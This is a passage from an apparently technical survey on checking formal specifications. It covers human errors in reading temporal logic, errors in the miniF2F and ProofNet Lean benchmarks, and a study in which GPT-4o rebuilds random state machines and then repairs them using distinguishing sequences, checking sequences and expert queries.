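| `Red U Blue` | Red stays on until Blue comes on, which may never happen | Blue must come on at some point, and Red stays on until then |
| `Red → X X X Red` | Whenever Red is on, it is on again three steps later | If Red is on at the first step, it is on at the fourth |
| `F (Red ∧ X G ¬Red)` | Red is on at exactly one step | Red is on at least once and eventually goes off for good |

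The misreading of U affected half of the 57 students, 9 of the 11 later students and two researchers. It can lead a reader to approve a formula that is too strict. Suppose a company wants an alarm to sound until someone resets it, and to sound forever if nobody does. The formula `alarm U reset` looks right, but it requires that someone eventually reset the alarm.

Four researchers misread the formula in the second row, which constrains only the first and fourth steps because it has no G in front. Leaving out a G was also the most common error when people wrote formulas themselves. Misreading is a particular risk when someone reviews a model's output, because a reviewer who assumes a missing G is there will accept a formula that is too weak.

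Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula meaning that Red is on in exactly one state, and the formula in the third row is an incorrect answer that people gave. Four answers from researchers contained this kind of error. The writers seem to have assumed that F refers to the first time Red is on, but it can refer to any time. If Red goes on, off, on and then off for good, the formula is satisfied, because F can refer to the second time Red is on. A correct version is `¬Red U (Red ∧ X G ¬Red)`.

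People made fewer mistakes in reading formulas than in writing them:

| Group | Errors translating formulas into English | Errors translating English into formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students | 24% | 47% |

This is somewhat reassuring, since judging a generated specification mostly involves reading. But these were one-line formulas, and people with prior experience with the logic still misread about one in seven of them.

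### Errors in expert-written Lean statements

Formal statements in published benchmarks also contain errors. miniF2F, which has 488 problems, mostly from competitions, and ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics, are widely used benchmarks that pair mathematical problems in English with Lean statements written by people. In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had experts check 859 of these statements. The experts found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the miniF2F statements and 38.5% of the ProofNet statements.

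The six annotators were senior doctoral students with research experience in Lean. For each statement, two of them independently compared the Lean version with the English and wrote down their reasons if they found a mismatch. A third, more senior annotator then reviewed their verdicts and comments and made the final decision. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the first two agreed.

One ProofNet exercise asks for a proof that a root of x⁵ + √2x³ + √5x² + √7x + √11 is algebraic of degree at most 80, meaning it is also a root of some polynomial with rational coefficients and degree 80 or less. The Lean version has 11 instead of √11 and "less than 80" instead of "at most 80". Both errors are easy to miss in a long line of symbols.

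Some of the other errors are more debatable. The annotators marked a miniF2F statement as incorrect if it included the answer when the English version only asked for it. Including the answer makes the problem easier, but a benchmark's designers might do it deliberately to give a prover a definite claim to prove.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) applied a stricter standard and found discrepancies in more than half of the miniF2F problems. It also compared the benchmark with the original competition problems and counted simplifications as discrepancies. For example, a problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and also asks when equality holds. The Lean version leaves out the second part.

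The two audits probably differ so much because they counted different things as errors. An expert error rate therefore means little without the rules for what counts as a match.

Ospanov and colleagues also found 16 statements that were impossible to prove. In one, r is a real number with ∛r + 1/∛r = 3, and the goal is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. This is true with the cube root taught in school. A reviewer comparing the Lean version with the original symbol by symbol would find no difference, but the Lean version uses a power function from Mathlib that gives different results for negative numbers, and the researchers proved that a negative r makes the statement false.

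### How far the evidence reaches

None of these studies measures exactly what a grading panel does, which is to compare a model's specification with a description.

In the STL experiments, participants knew the goal and had to work out whether a formula permitted any plan that would miss it. This mainly tests whether people notice that a specification is too weak. A specification that permitted one winning plan and no others counted as valid, even though it would be much too strict for someone who wanted to allow every winning plan. Comparing a formula with a text is often easier, because a reader can go through it clause by clause, so the 45% and 65% figures should not be treated as estimates of how accurately experts grade. But the two tasks overlap, because some mismatches, like the cube root, show up only when the reader works out what the formula implies.

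Most participants in the STL experiments were also not specialists. They were mainly volunteers from the general public, and even the specialists were new to the task. Siu and colleagues point out that people who work in formal methods do not necessarily practise checking specifications by hand. They also describe earlier experiments with Z, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training. The 15% error rate among Greenman's researchers and the Lean audits are better evidence about specialists. However, the audits measure mistakes that survived in published statements, and a reviewer might have caught some of them.

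Finally, both STL experiments and the LTL study tested people working alone. The majority vote described earlier helps only if each grader is usually right, and makes things worse if each is usually wrong, as participants in the first STL experiment were about specifications that allowed a loss. If each of three graders independently has a 40% chance of noticing a certain kind of flaw, the chance that at least two notice it is 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6, or about 35%. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

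A panel worried about false acceptances should therefore discuss every specification that even one member objects to. This takes more work. If each of three graders independently objects to 10% of faithful specifications, the panel would discuss about 27% of them. Graders should also give written reasons, as Chen's annotators did, because one grader who can point to √11 should outweigh two who missed it.

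When experts tend to approve specifications, their agreement is also weaker evidence that the specifications are correct. *SpecSyn* (2026), which presents a system for generating contracts for C programs, had 17 trained graduate students rate how well specifications captured what the programs were meant to do. Their ratings varied less for SpecSyn's specifications than for those from other methods, and the paper treats this as strong agreement that SpecSyn's specifications were accurate. A panel can check whether its members approve too readily by mixing in specifications with known errors and counting how many they catch.

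### What errors in the answer key do to a benchmark

Suppose a benchmark has errors in 38.5% of its reference specifications, as ProofNet does, and accepts only answers equivalent to the reference. A perfect translator would score 61.5%, while a model that had memorized the references would score 100%.

The errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A is faithful 80% of the time and never repeats the experts' mistakes. It scores 0.8 × 61.5%, or about 49%. Model B is faithful half the time, but it also reproduces half of the incorrect references, perhaps because it saw them in training. It scores 0.5 × 61.5% + 0.5 × 38.5% = 50%, slightly above model A.

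Ospanov and colleagues suspect that specialized models had seen the original miniF2F benchmark in training, so memorization is a realistic concern. When they corrected the benchmark, human graders found that the accuracy of Kimina, a model trained specifically for autoformalization, fell from 88.1% to 79.5% on the test problems, while that of o4-mini, a general-purpose model, rose from 46.3% to 51.6%.

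The corrections also lowered the score of Goedel-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, from 82.0% of test statements proved to 74.2%. Thirteen of the 244 original statements were impossible to prove, and Goedel-V2 proved eight of them after the researchers fixed them. But many other statements had been too easy, and correcting those lowered the score by more than the eight new proofs raised it.

The result was the opposite when Kimina first translated the English problems into Lean and Goedel-V2 then tried to prove the translations. The two models solved 69.7% of the problems, up from 49.2%, with no credit for proving a greatly simplified version. Part of this increase came from clearer English, but the researchers had also added answers to some problems, which made them easier. The models solved 61.5% in a version that kept the original competition wording and withheld the answers.

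## Random state machines in place of the expert

In benchmarks such as ProofNet, a person writes the formal version of an existing text and sometimes makes mistakes. The simulation by Nguena Timo and colleagues, posted in March 2026, avoids such mistakes by generating the text from a random state machine, which later stands in for the expert.

### From a machine to a text and back

The simulation has four steps:

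1. A program draws a random deterministic Mealy machine with a chosen number of states, inputs and outputs.
2. Another program writes one English sentence for each transition, using randomly chosen templates.
3. GPT-4o receives only the sentences and returns a table with one row per transition.
4. A program compares this table with the hidden machine.

For a transition from s3 to s4, the templates can produce "when it is in s3, it returns 0 and it reaches s4 if b occurs". They can also put the output first and the starting state last, or call the machine "the system" or "the application". They allow thousands of wordings for each transition, but every wording includes the current state, the input, the output and the next state. The prompt also requires the machine to be deterministic and complete, meaning that it has a transition for every state and input.

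The main experiments used five inputs and two outputs. A five-state machine therefore has 25 transitions, and a ten-state machine has 50.

### Comparing the two machines

The text names every state, so a program can match states by name and compare the machines one transition at a time. Nguena Timo and colleagues distinguish four types of fault:

- *Additional transition*: the generated machine has a transition that the hidden machine lacks.
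- *Missing transition*: the generated machine has no transition for some state and input.
- *Wrong output*: the transition exists but produces the wrong output.
- *Wrong target*: the transition exists but leads to the wrong state.

The hidden machine has a transition for every state and input. An additional transition in this experiment therefore usually means that GPT-4o wrote two conflicting rows for the same state and input, which makes its machine nondeterministic.

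A list of faults does not show how they affect behaviour, so the researchers use a *distinguishing automaton*, which runs both machines in parallel. Each of its states pairs the hidden machine's current state with the generated machine's. If an input produces the same output from both machines, the automaton moves to the next pair. Otherwise, it moves to a special end state. An input sequence that reaches the end state is a *distinguishing sequence*. If none exists and both machines are complete, they are equivalent.

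Take the four-state machine from the first section, which outputs 1 every second time an a directly follows a b. Suppose the model makes one mistake and sends s3 on input b back to s3 instead of on to s4. The input b, a, b, a then has this effect:

| Input | Hidden machine | Generated machine | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | s1 to s2 | s1 to s2 | 0 and 0 |
| a | s2 to s3 | s2 to s3 | 0 and 0 |
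| b | s3 to s4 | s3 to s3 | 0 and 0 |
| a | s4 to s1 | s3 to s3 | 1 and 0 |

The hidden machine produces 0, 0, 0, 1 and the generated one produces 0, 0, 0, 0. The machines go to different states on the third input, but their outputs differ only on the fourth. No shorter sequence reveals the fault, because the hidden machine can't output a 1 before the fourth input. Seven of the generated machine's eight transitions are correct, but it never outputs 1 because no transition from another state leads to s4.

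The search is fast. Two ten-state machines form at most 100 pairs, so with five inputs there are at most 500 steps to check. But the automaton can take a step only if both machines have a transition for the input, so a missing transition must be handled separately. One fault can also hide another. If the model had also written output 0 for s4 on input a, comparing transitions would find both faults, but no input sequence could expose the wrong output until someone repaired the route to s4.

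### How often GPT-4o got a machine wrong

GPT-4o rebuilt the four-state example correctly. Nguena Timo and colleagues then tested four repair methods on larger machines, one in each experiment. The table shows how many machines were faulty before any repair, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

| Repair method under test | Faulty five-state machines | 95% interval | Faulty ten-state machines | 95% interval |
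|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the wrong transitions | 2 of 30 | 2–21% | 9 of 30 | 17–48% |
| Giving distinguishing sequences | 1 of 30 | 1–17% | 7 of 30 | 12–41% |
| Checking sequences | 5 of 30 | 7–34% | not tested | |
| Fault models, with a new prompt | 15 of 30 | 33–67% | 26 of 30 | 70–95% |

The researchers also tried a single machine with 25 states, which GPT-4o rebuilt correctly. One success is compatible with a true success rate from about 21% to 100%, so it gives almost no evidence of how reliably GPT-4o rebuilds machines of that size. Their results list a 100% repair rate for this machine, although there was nothing to repair.

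The figure of 2 faulty machines in the first row is doubtful. The researchers report an average of 0.033 faults per five-state machine, which is one fault in 30 machines, but two faulty machines would have at least two faults between them.

For the ten-state machines in the same experiment, the reported averages work out to 33 faults: 13 missing transitions, 10 wrong targets, 8 wrong outputs and 2 additional transitions. GPT-4o made about one fault per 45 transitions, out of 1,500 in all, and got almost a third of the machines wrong. If the faults had been spread at random, about two-thirds of the machines would have had at least one, but they were concentrated, with 11 of the 33 in a single machine. Nguena Timo and colleagues describe missing transitions and wrong outputs as the most frequent faults, but in their averages wrong targets were slightly more common than wrong outputs.

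### What reruns and a new prompt do to the estimate

The first three experiments found 2, 1 and 5 faulty five-state machines, or 8 of 90 (9%) in total, and chance could plausibly explain the differences between these counts. Chance is very unlikely to explain the jump to 15 of 30 in the fourth experiment, or the jump from 7 and 9 to 26 among the ten-state machines.

The researchers changed the prompt in the fourth experiment to show that their approach as a whole is robust to prompt wording. GPT-4o got 50% of the five-state machines wrong in that experiment, compared with 9% in the other three, which suggests that the generation step is sensitive to wording. The new prompt is the likely explanation, but the experiment cannot isolate its effect unless everything else stayed the same.

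The confidence intervals account for chance in which 30 machines were drawn, but not for changes to the prompt. Someone who had seen only the second row of the table might reasonably have concluded that the error rate was below 17%.

Language models are often sensitive to how a prompt is worded. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) cites several studies in which rewording a question altered a model's individual answers, even when its overall accuracy hardly changed. One remedy from that literature is to try several prompts and report the best, worst and average results. In a simulation like this one, researchers could test every prompt on the same machines and descriptions, then count the machines that the model gets right with one prompt and wrong with another.

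Repeated runs with the same prompt measure how stable a model's answers are. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) ran six models five times on each of 15 requirements. Their consistency score is the share of pairs of runs that agree. Five runs make ten pairs, so if four runs give the same formula and one gives another, six pairs agree and the score is 0.6. A model that repeats the same wrong formula five times scores 1, so correctness must be checked separately.

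The choice of interval also matters with so few machines. The usual formula for a proportion p out of n cases is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 0 successes out of 7, this formula gives 0% with no margin of error, although seven failures don't prove that success is impossible. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that such formulas usually gave intervals that were too narrow on simulated benchmarks. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which the table above uses, or a Bayesian one. For 0 out of n, the upper end of the Wilson interval is 3.84/(n + 3.84), so 0 out of 7 is compatible with a true rate of up to 35%.

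A larger sample would have been easy to obtain, because random machines need no expert time. The LLM-FSM benchmark described earlier has 1,000 of them. With that many machines and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way.

### Repairs that use the answer key

Two of the four repair methods work only if the researchers already have the correct machine. Nguena Timo and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since anyone with the correct machine has no need for a generated one. They wanted to find out what kind of feedback GPT-4o can use. (The other two methods get their information from questions that a human expert could answer, and the next section covers them.)

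In the simplest method, a program compares the two machines and adds three lists to the original prompt: transitions to add, transitions to remove and transitions to keep. It repeats this until the machine is right or it reaches a limit, which is 25 attempts for five states and 50 for ten. (The published template swaps the first two lists. This is presumably a naming slip, because a prompt that asked for the wrong transitions would hardly have worked so well.)

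This repaired all the faulty machines, two with five states and nine with ten. The task was easy because the transitions to add and those to keep together make up the entire hidden machine, so GPT-4o only had to copy it out. Two of the ten-state machines still took more than one attempt.

The other method gives the model examples of correct behaviour. A program searches the distinguishing automaton for sequences on which the machines differ, and the prompt lists each sequence with its correct output. For the four-state example, the prompt to GPT-4o would give 0, 0, 0, 1 as the correct output for b, a, b, a. The method repaired the one faulty five-state machine on the first attempt, but none of the seven ten-state machines.

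Although these samples are tiny, the difference at ten states is hard to explain by chance. If both methods were equally effective, a split of nine out of nine against none out of seven would occur about once in 11,440 times.

Example sequences are harder to use because they do not identify the faulty transition. In the four-state example, the correct repair is to redirect s3 on input b to s4. But the model could also leave that transition unchanged and change the output of s3 on input a to 1. The machine would then produce 0, 0, 0, 1 for b, a, b, a, as requested, but would output 0, 0, 1 instead of 0, 0, 0 for b, a, a. The original description is still in the prompt and rules this repair out, so the model could in principle find the mistake by rereading the sentence about s3. Nguena Timo and colleagues suggest, without testing either explanation, that GPT-4o's attention is spread too thinly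 over long prompts or that the prompts need improvement.

Newer models make somewhat better use of such feedback. In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash build finite automata, state machines that accept or reject strings of letters. When a model got one wrong, the researchers showed it strings that its automaton wrongly accepted or rejected. This corrected 57–85% of the failures on easy problems and 31–53% on hard ones, depending on the model. The researchers then gave the models two more hints, the last of which described the exact error, but 39–54% of the failures on hard problems remained after all three hints.

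### Why use synthetic data?

Nguena Timo and colleagues simulate the expert because only human experts can judge a machine built from real requirements, and replacing them with hidden machines makes the evaluation automatic. They consider their data representative of real data and point out that real machines in a given field often have fewer than 25 states. They also argue that their text is harder for a model than a real description because it lacks the context of an application. Based on early trials with examples from a tutorial on automata learning, they expect realistic descriptions to help GPT-4o generate or repair a machine.

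Another advantage of the method is that a model cannot have memorized a state machine that a program has just generated at random. The benchmark results in the previous section suggest that memorization is a real problem with published answer keys.

The claim that the data are representative is weaker. The Automata Wiki, a collection of state machines taken from real protocols and embedded systems, exists partly because algorithms for learning and testing such machines often perform very differently on random ones. Those are conventional algorithms, but their results are a reason to check whether language models also perform differently on random machines. In a real machine, the transitions follow from what the system is for, which gives a reader clues that a random machine lacks. For example, a reader who knows that a printer stops printing when it runs out of paper can spot a transition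 that has it keep printing.

This supports the researchers' argument that missing context makes the task harder. But context helps most when a text leaves something out, and the template sentences leave nothing out. A short program given the templates could rebuild every machine from its sentences without a mistake. The simulation therefore measures how accurately a model transfers 25 or 50 stated facts into a table. Mistakes at this task are a bad sign for harder ones, but success would not show that a model can work out what a person means.

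### When the text does not list the transitions

The automata in Shelat and colleagues' study show how much the form of the description matters. One task is to accept exactly the strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last letter is a. This description doesn't mention states, so the model has to work out that the automaton must remember the last three letters, which takes eight states.

The three models solved 84–90% of 90 problems taken from textbooks and websites. On 180 new problems, GPT-5.1 solved 21%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 29% and Grok 4.1 59%. For 120 of these, the researchers also began with a hidden random machine, but converted it into a regular expression (a compact formula for a set of strings) and gave the model only that. The expression is still unambiguous, so nearly all the difficulty is in constructing the machine.

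Shelat and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to memorization of familiar problems. The new problems were also harder, with many deeply nested expressions, so novelty accounts for only part of the drop. All three models are from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

Human wording adds a further difficulty. In *Neural Generation of Regular Expressions from Natural Language with Minimal Domain Knowledge*, Locascio, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) generated 10,000 regular expressions with template descriptions, then paid online workers to rephrase the descriptions. Their neural network produced an equivalent expression for 88.7% of the template descriptions in the test set, but for only 58.2% of the rephrased ones. Some workers may have changed the meaning by accident, which would account for part of the gap. The network is also far weaker than a modern language model, so the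 figures don't indicate how well current models would do. Still, the study directly compares template and human wording for the same hidden answers, and Nguena Timo and colleagues could add the same rephrasing step to their simulation.

There is no equally clean comparison for state machines. When Abdulkarim and colleagues gave GPT-4o course problems in ordinary prose, it found fewer than half of the expected parts, even though they had chosen clear and concise descriptions. Their machines had more kinds of parts and were scored differently, so the two results aren't directly comparable. In a follow-up at the same university, Abdelrahman Ibrahim, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Automated State Machine Generation and Assessment*, tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 on nine such problems. Its overall F1 reached 0.90 when a second prompt asked it to check its draft for common errors,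 but it still missed about 30% of the actions and 20% of the guards. Template sentences never leave these parts implicit, but ordinary descriptions often do, which is how the researchers explained the misses.

### Knowledge outside the text

In industry, the description may leave out some of the meaning. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a requirement for satellite control software that applies when the rotation rates on all axes have stayed below 0.15° per second for 44.8 seconds. An engineer knows that the software tracks this with a single variable, `dwCount`, which a separate table in the document explains. The requirement also says that the software "switches from" one mode to another, and the engineer knows that this happens in the next control cycle, 128 milliseconds later. A model given only the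 sentence can't infer either fact.

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes how models tend to default to F, the operator for "at some point", when an aerospace requirement does not state its timing. The resulting formula is too weak if the engineers meant "immediately".

Ma and colleagues fill such gaps using a dictionary built from the document's tables and help from domain experts. Their system achieved 85% precision and 88% recall on 79 real requirements. A hidden random machine cannot test how well a system fills these gaps, because the sentences state everything there is to know about the machine.

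### An expert who is never wrong

The hidden machine answers every question instantly and correctly, but human experts do not, as the previous section showed. The aerospace study itself contains a small example of expert error. Its text translates the rotation condition as `dwCount > 44.8s`, while one of its illustrations gives `dwCount <= 44.8s` for the same words, so at least one of the two is wrong.

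Experts also disagree about state machines. Abdelrahman Ibrahim and colleagues had two people grade each generated machine independently, and their agreement exceeded a weighted kappa of 0.8 in only 43.5% of cases. (Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that treats near-agreement more leniently.)

Making the simulated expert fallible would be easy. Research on automata learning, in which a program infers a machine by asking questions about it, traditionally assumes an all-knowing teacher as well. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (2023) relaxes this assumption and replaces symbols at random with a fixed probability. If the simulated expert got each output wrong 2% of the time, it would have an 8% chance of making a mistake in a sequence of four outputs and a 64% chance in a sequence of fifty. During a repair, each mistake could lead the model to change a transition that was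 already correct.

Modeling human error as random noise still makes it look easier to deal with than it is. Experts make more mistakes as they tire during a session, and an expert who misunderstands the system gives the same wrong answer every time, so asking again does not help.

### When nobody has decided yet

The simulation also assumes that a complete answer exists before anyone writes the text. But the author of a real description may never have considered some cases, as the rotated-word exercise in the first section showed.

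Real descriptions can also be loosely worded, and a loosely worded requirement often has more than one correct formalization. Newcomb and Ochoa therefore used the formulas they had written in advance for their 15 requirements only as guides for grading. *LTLGuard* (2026), which presents a system for translating requirements into temporal logic, includes a more extreme case from an existing test set: "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". The researchers could not work out what this meant even after reading the reference formula. A grader who marks a translation of that sentence wrong is comparing it with someone else's guess at its meaning. The sensible response would be to ask the person who wrote it, but the simulation gives a model no credit for asking.

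## Asking the expert about single behaviours

The author of a system's description can often say what the system should do in one situation without being able to draw its state machine. Someone who has never thought about the states of a coffee machine still knows that it should make coffee after a user adds water, inserts a pod and presses the button. In two of their four repair methods, Nguena Timo and colleagues assume that the expert can work out the right outputs for a sequence of inputs but does not know which states and transitions the machine should have.

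### Membership and equivalence queries

In automata learning, a program called the learner reconstructs an unknown machine by putting questions to a teacher, which may be a person, a device or another program. Frohme (2019), in *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences*, explains the two standard questions with a coffee machine like the one above:

- A *membership query* gives a sequence of inputs and asks how the machine responds. For example, what happens if someone inserts a pod and presses the button without adding water? (Frohme's machine breaks.)
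- An *equivalence query* presents a complete machine and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the teacher must supply a *counterexample*, a sequence of inputs to which it responds wrongly.

The learner can infer the states from the answers. For example, the four-state machine from the first section outputs 1 every second time an a directly follows a b. The input a produces 0 at the start but 1 after b, a, b, so the machine must be in different states at those two points. Angluin's L\* algorithm (1987) collects such answers in a table. Each row stands for a sequence that leads to a state, and each column for a sequence to try from that state, so rows with different entries must lead to different states. Once every one-step extension of a row matches an existing row, the table describes a complete machine, which the learner presents in an equivalence query. A counterexample reveals a state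 that the table lacks, and the learner continues from there.

People can answer membership queries far more easily than equivalence queries because each one concerns a single case. To answer an equivalence query, the expert must compare a whole machine with everything they want, which is the original problem of judging the specification. The participants who judged whether a formula would always make a robot win faced a similar task, and only 45% of their answers were right.

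The learner needs equivalence queries. *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) cites a proof by Moore that no finite number of membership queries is enough to identify an unknown machine. However many membership queries the learner makes, a larger machine could give the same answers and differ on a longer sequence.

*Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) proves that a "no" to an equivalence query is not enough either if it comes without a counterexample. For example, a machine that accepts a single secret string of twenty a's and b's needs only 22 states, but there are 1,048,576 possible strings. Each "no" may rule out just one of them, while a counterexample would reveal the secret string at once.

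Language models also benefit from counterexamples. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) had models infer a regular expression from labelled strings, while a program with access to the correct answer supplied counterexamples. On the hardest problems, the success rate rose from 3.2% to 38.1% in one collection and from 38.9% to 74.1% in another. Their system also made the model reflect on its mistakes and retry, so counterexamples account for only part of the gain.

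When nobody can answer an equivalence query, learners usually replace it with many membership queries, chosen at random or systematically. If a machine responds wrongly to 1% of sequences, about 300 random questions give a 95% chance of including one of them. A device can answer 300 questions in moments, but few experts would want to.

### One long question per attempt

Choosing better questions can greatly reduce how many the expert must answer. A *checking sequence* for a machine with n states is a sequence of inputs and outputs that no non-equivalent machine with n states can produce. If the expert gives the same outputs as the generated machine for the inputs in this sequence, and the intended machine also has n states, the generated machine must be correct.

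For example, a model might generate a two-state machine for a lamp whose single button turns it on and off alternately. Three presses, with the outputs on, off, on, form a checking sequence. The first two outputs differ, so the machine must have changed state after the first press. The third output matches the first, so the machine must have changed back, and because it has only two states, it will keep alternating.

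The check is reliable only if the assumption about the number of states holds. Suppose the author wants a lamp that stays on permanently after the third press. The intended machine then has three states, but the expert would still correctly answer on, off, on, and the check would accept the wrong machine. This could not easily happen in the simulation by Nguena Timo and colleagues because their descriptions name every state, which ordinary descriptions rarely do.

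Their procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o generates a machine, and a program fills in any missing transitions.
2. A program computes a checking sequence for this machine.
3. The expert gives the correct outputs for the sequence. (In the experiment, the hidden machine did this.)
4. If the outputs match, the procedure accepts the machine. Otherwise, it adds the sequence and the correct outputs to the prompt, and GPT-4o tries again.

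GPT-4o repaired one of the five faulty machines on the first attempt and another on the third, but never repaired the other three. Two successes out of five are compatible with a true repair rate from about 12% to 77%. A checking sequence exposes any fault in a machine of the right size, so the failures came from how GPT-4o used the answers. The method also doesn't stop GPT-4o from returning to a machine it has already tried.

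The expert has to analyse only one sequence per attempt, but it may be very long, and a single wrong output can cause a correct machine to be rejected. Computing the sequence is also slow. The experiments covered only five-state machines because the computation already takes too long with eight or nine states.

### Eliminating candidate repairs

The second procedure uses a program instead of GPT-4o to repair the generated machine. The program adds alternative transitions for the mistakes that the model tends to make, which produces a *mutation machine*. Choosing one transition for each state and input gives a deterministic machine, so the mutation machine contains a set of candidate repairs. The four-state example has eight transitions, and allowing either output for each gives 2⁸ = 256 candidates.

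A solver then finds an input sequence for which two candidates give different outputs. The expert gives the correct outputs, and the program discards every candidate whose outputs differ from them. This repeats until the remaining candidates all behave alike.

If each answer halves the set, narrowing 256 candidates to one takes eight answers. An answer that contains several outputs can eliminate more than half. In the four-state example, the sequence a, b, b, a, a, b, b, a uses every transition exactly once, so the expert could give all eight outputs in one answer. Either way, the expert has to provide at least eight outputs, so the choice is between several short questions and one long one.

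Nguena Timo and colleagues tested this method with the hidden machines as experts:

| | Five states | Ten states |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty machines | 15 | 26 |
| Repaired machines | 15 | 26 |
| Most questions for one machine | 30 | 89 |
| Longest question | 4 inputs | 5 inputs |
| Cases with transitions added from the answer key | 4 | 12 |
| Most transitions added in one case | 4 | 5 |

Each question had at most five inputs, but 89 questions could still require the expert to give as many as 445 outputs, for a machine with only 50 transitions. The researchers acknowledge that they need to reduce this number.

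The 100% success rate also depends on the researchers already knowing the correct machine. The mutation machines allowed for wrong outputs and missing transitions, and whenever the correct machine was not among the candidates, the researchers added the transitions it needed. They did this in 4 of 15 cases with five states and 12 of 26 with ten, though they describe it as happening only a few times. Without these additions, the method would have repaired about 73% of the faulty five-state machines and 54% of the ten-state ones.

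Nobody could add those transitions in practice, and the expert might not notice that they were needed. Take the faulty copy of the four-state example from the previous section, which sends s3 on input b back to s3 instead of on to s4. If the mutation machine allows only for wrong outputs, six short questions cover every transition that the faulty machine can reach:

| Question | Correct outputs | Faulty machine's outputs |
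|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 |
| b, a | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| b, b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| b, a, a | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| b, a, b | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

These answers eliminate every candidate that behaves differently from the faulty machine. The procedure therefore confirms a machine that never outputs 1, even though the expert made no mistakes. Nguena Timo and colleagues recommend testing the repaired machine, which could catch this kind of error.

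Allowing for wrong targets as well as wrong outputs would solve the problem but add many more candidates. In a ten-state machine with two outputs, each of the 50 transitions would have 20 possible versions, making about 10⁶⁵ candidates. If each answer halved the remaining candidates, finding the right one would take about 216 answers, compared with 50 if only the outputs were in doubt.

### How mistakes add up

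If each of a human expert's answers independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in n answers is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Answers | Chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|
| 8 | 8% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 89 | 59% |

To have a 95% chance of getting all 89 right, the expert could make only about one mistake in 1,700 answers.

One wrong answer from the expert ruins the result, because the program permanently discards every candidate that disagrees with it, including the correct one. Later answers may then eliminate all the remaining candidates, which shows that something went wrong. Otherwise, the program returns a wrong machine that agrees with all the expert's answers.

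If three experts made mistakes independently, asking all three each question and taking the majority answer would reduce the 59% to about 3%, but would require 267 answers.

### Testing where programs disagree

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of questioning with people. Its system, TiCoder, works with ordinary Python programs. A language model writes several candidate programs and tests, and the system runs every test on every program. It then shows the user a test, and the user says whether it should pass.

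Lahiri, one of TiCoder's developers, gives the example of a user who asks for a program that finds the shared elements of two lists. The system prompts the user to say whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. If the user says no, the system discards the programs that keep the duplicates.

TiCoder chooses the test that splits the programs most evenly. It counts how many programs pass each test and how many fail, then scores the test by dividing the smaller count by the larger. A test that every program passes scores 0. A 50–50 split scores 1, and either answer from the user then removes half of the programs.

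Because the scoring ignores programs that crash, it can rank an unhelpful question highly. For one task, the highest-ranked test used an empty list, on which 8 programs passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The reference program was undefined for empty lists, so the correct response was "undefined", which eliminates no programs.

In the user study, 15 programmers each completed three tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task had five candidate programs, and participants had to decide which, if any, was correct. One assistant showed all five immediately. The other two first asked about two tests and removed the programs that contradicted the answers.

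| Assistant | Correct evaluations | Average time | Reported mental workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| User says whether each test should pass | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| User supplies the expected output | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The increase from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the increase to 64% and the differences in time were not. The study had only 15 participants, and Lahiri's description of them as professional developers is misleading because nine were academics. The researchers also chose tasks for which the model could write useful tests. Even so, doubling the rate of correct evaluations without adding time is a substantial improvement.

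The participants' mistakes show that the form of a question affects how often people answer it correctly. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1,2,4,6], the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown this answer agreed that it was right, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. That error rate is much higher than the 1% assumed above, although the case was deliberately tricky. Fakhoury and colleagues caution that people might also have approved 3 if the system had suggested it. On another task, however, everyone who saw incorrect tests rejected them.

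This suggests that an expert using a mutation machine could choose the correct outputs from a list instead of writing them out, and would probably make fewer mistakes. The solver already lists the output sequences that the remaining candidates could produce, so a program could show the expert that list with a "none of these" option. In TiCoder, as with a mutation machine, a wrong answer removes every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to let users skip a question.

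They also ran TiCoder on 591 benchmark problems with a simulated user, whose answers came from the reference programs. On one of the two benchmarks, GPT-4's top-ranked program was right 67% of the time without questions, 82% after one pass-or-fail question and 84% after five. Most of the improvement came from the first question, though weaker models continued to improve with more. The researchers report an average gain of about 46 percentage points after five questions when the simulated user also corrected wrong outputs, but the gains in their table average only about 33.5 points. They consider the simulated results an upper bound, because real users make mistakes.

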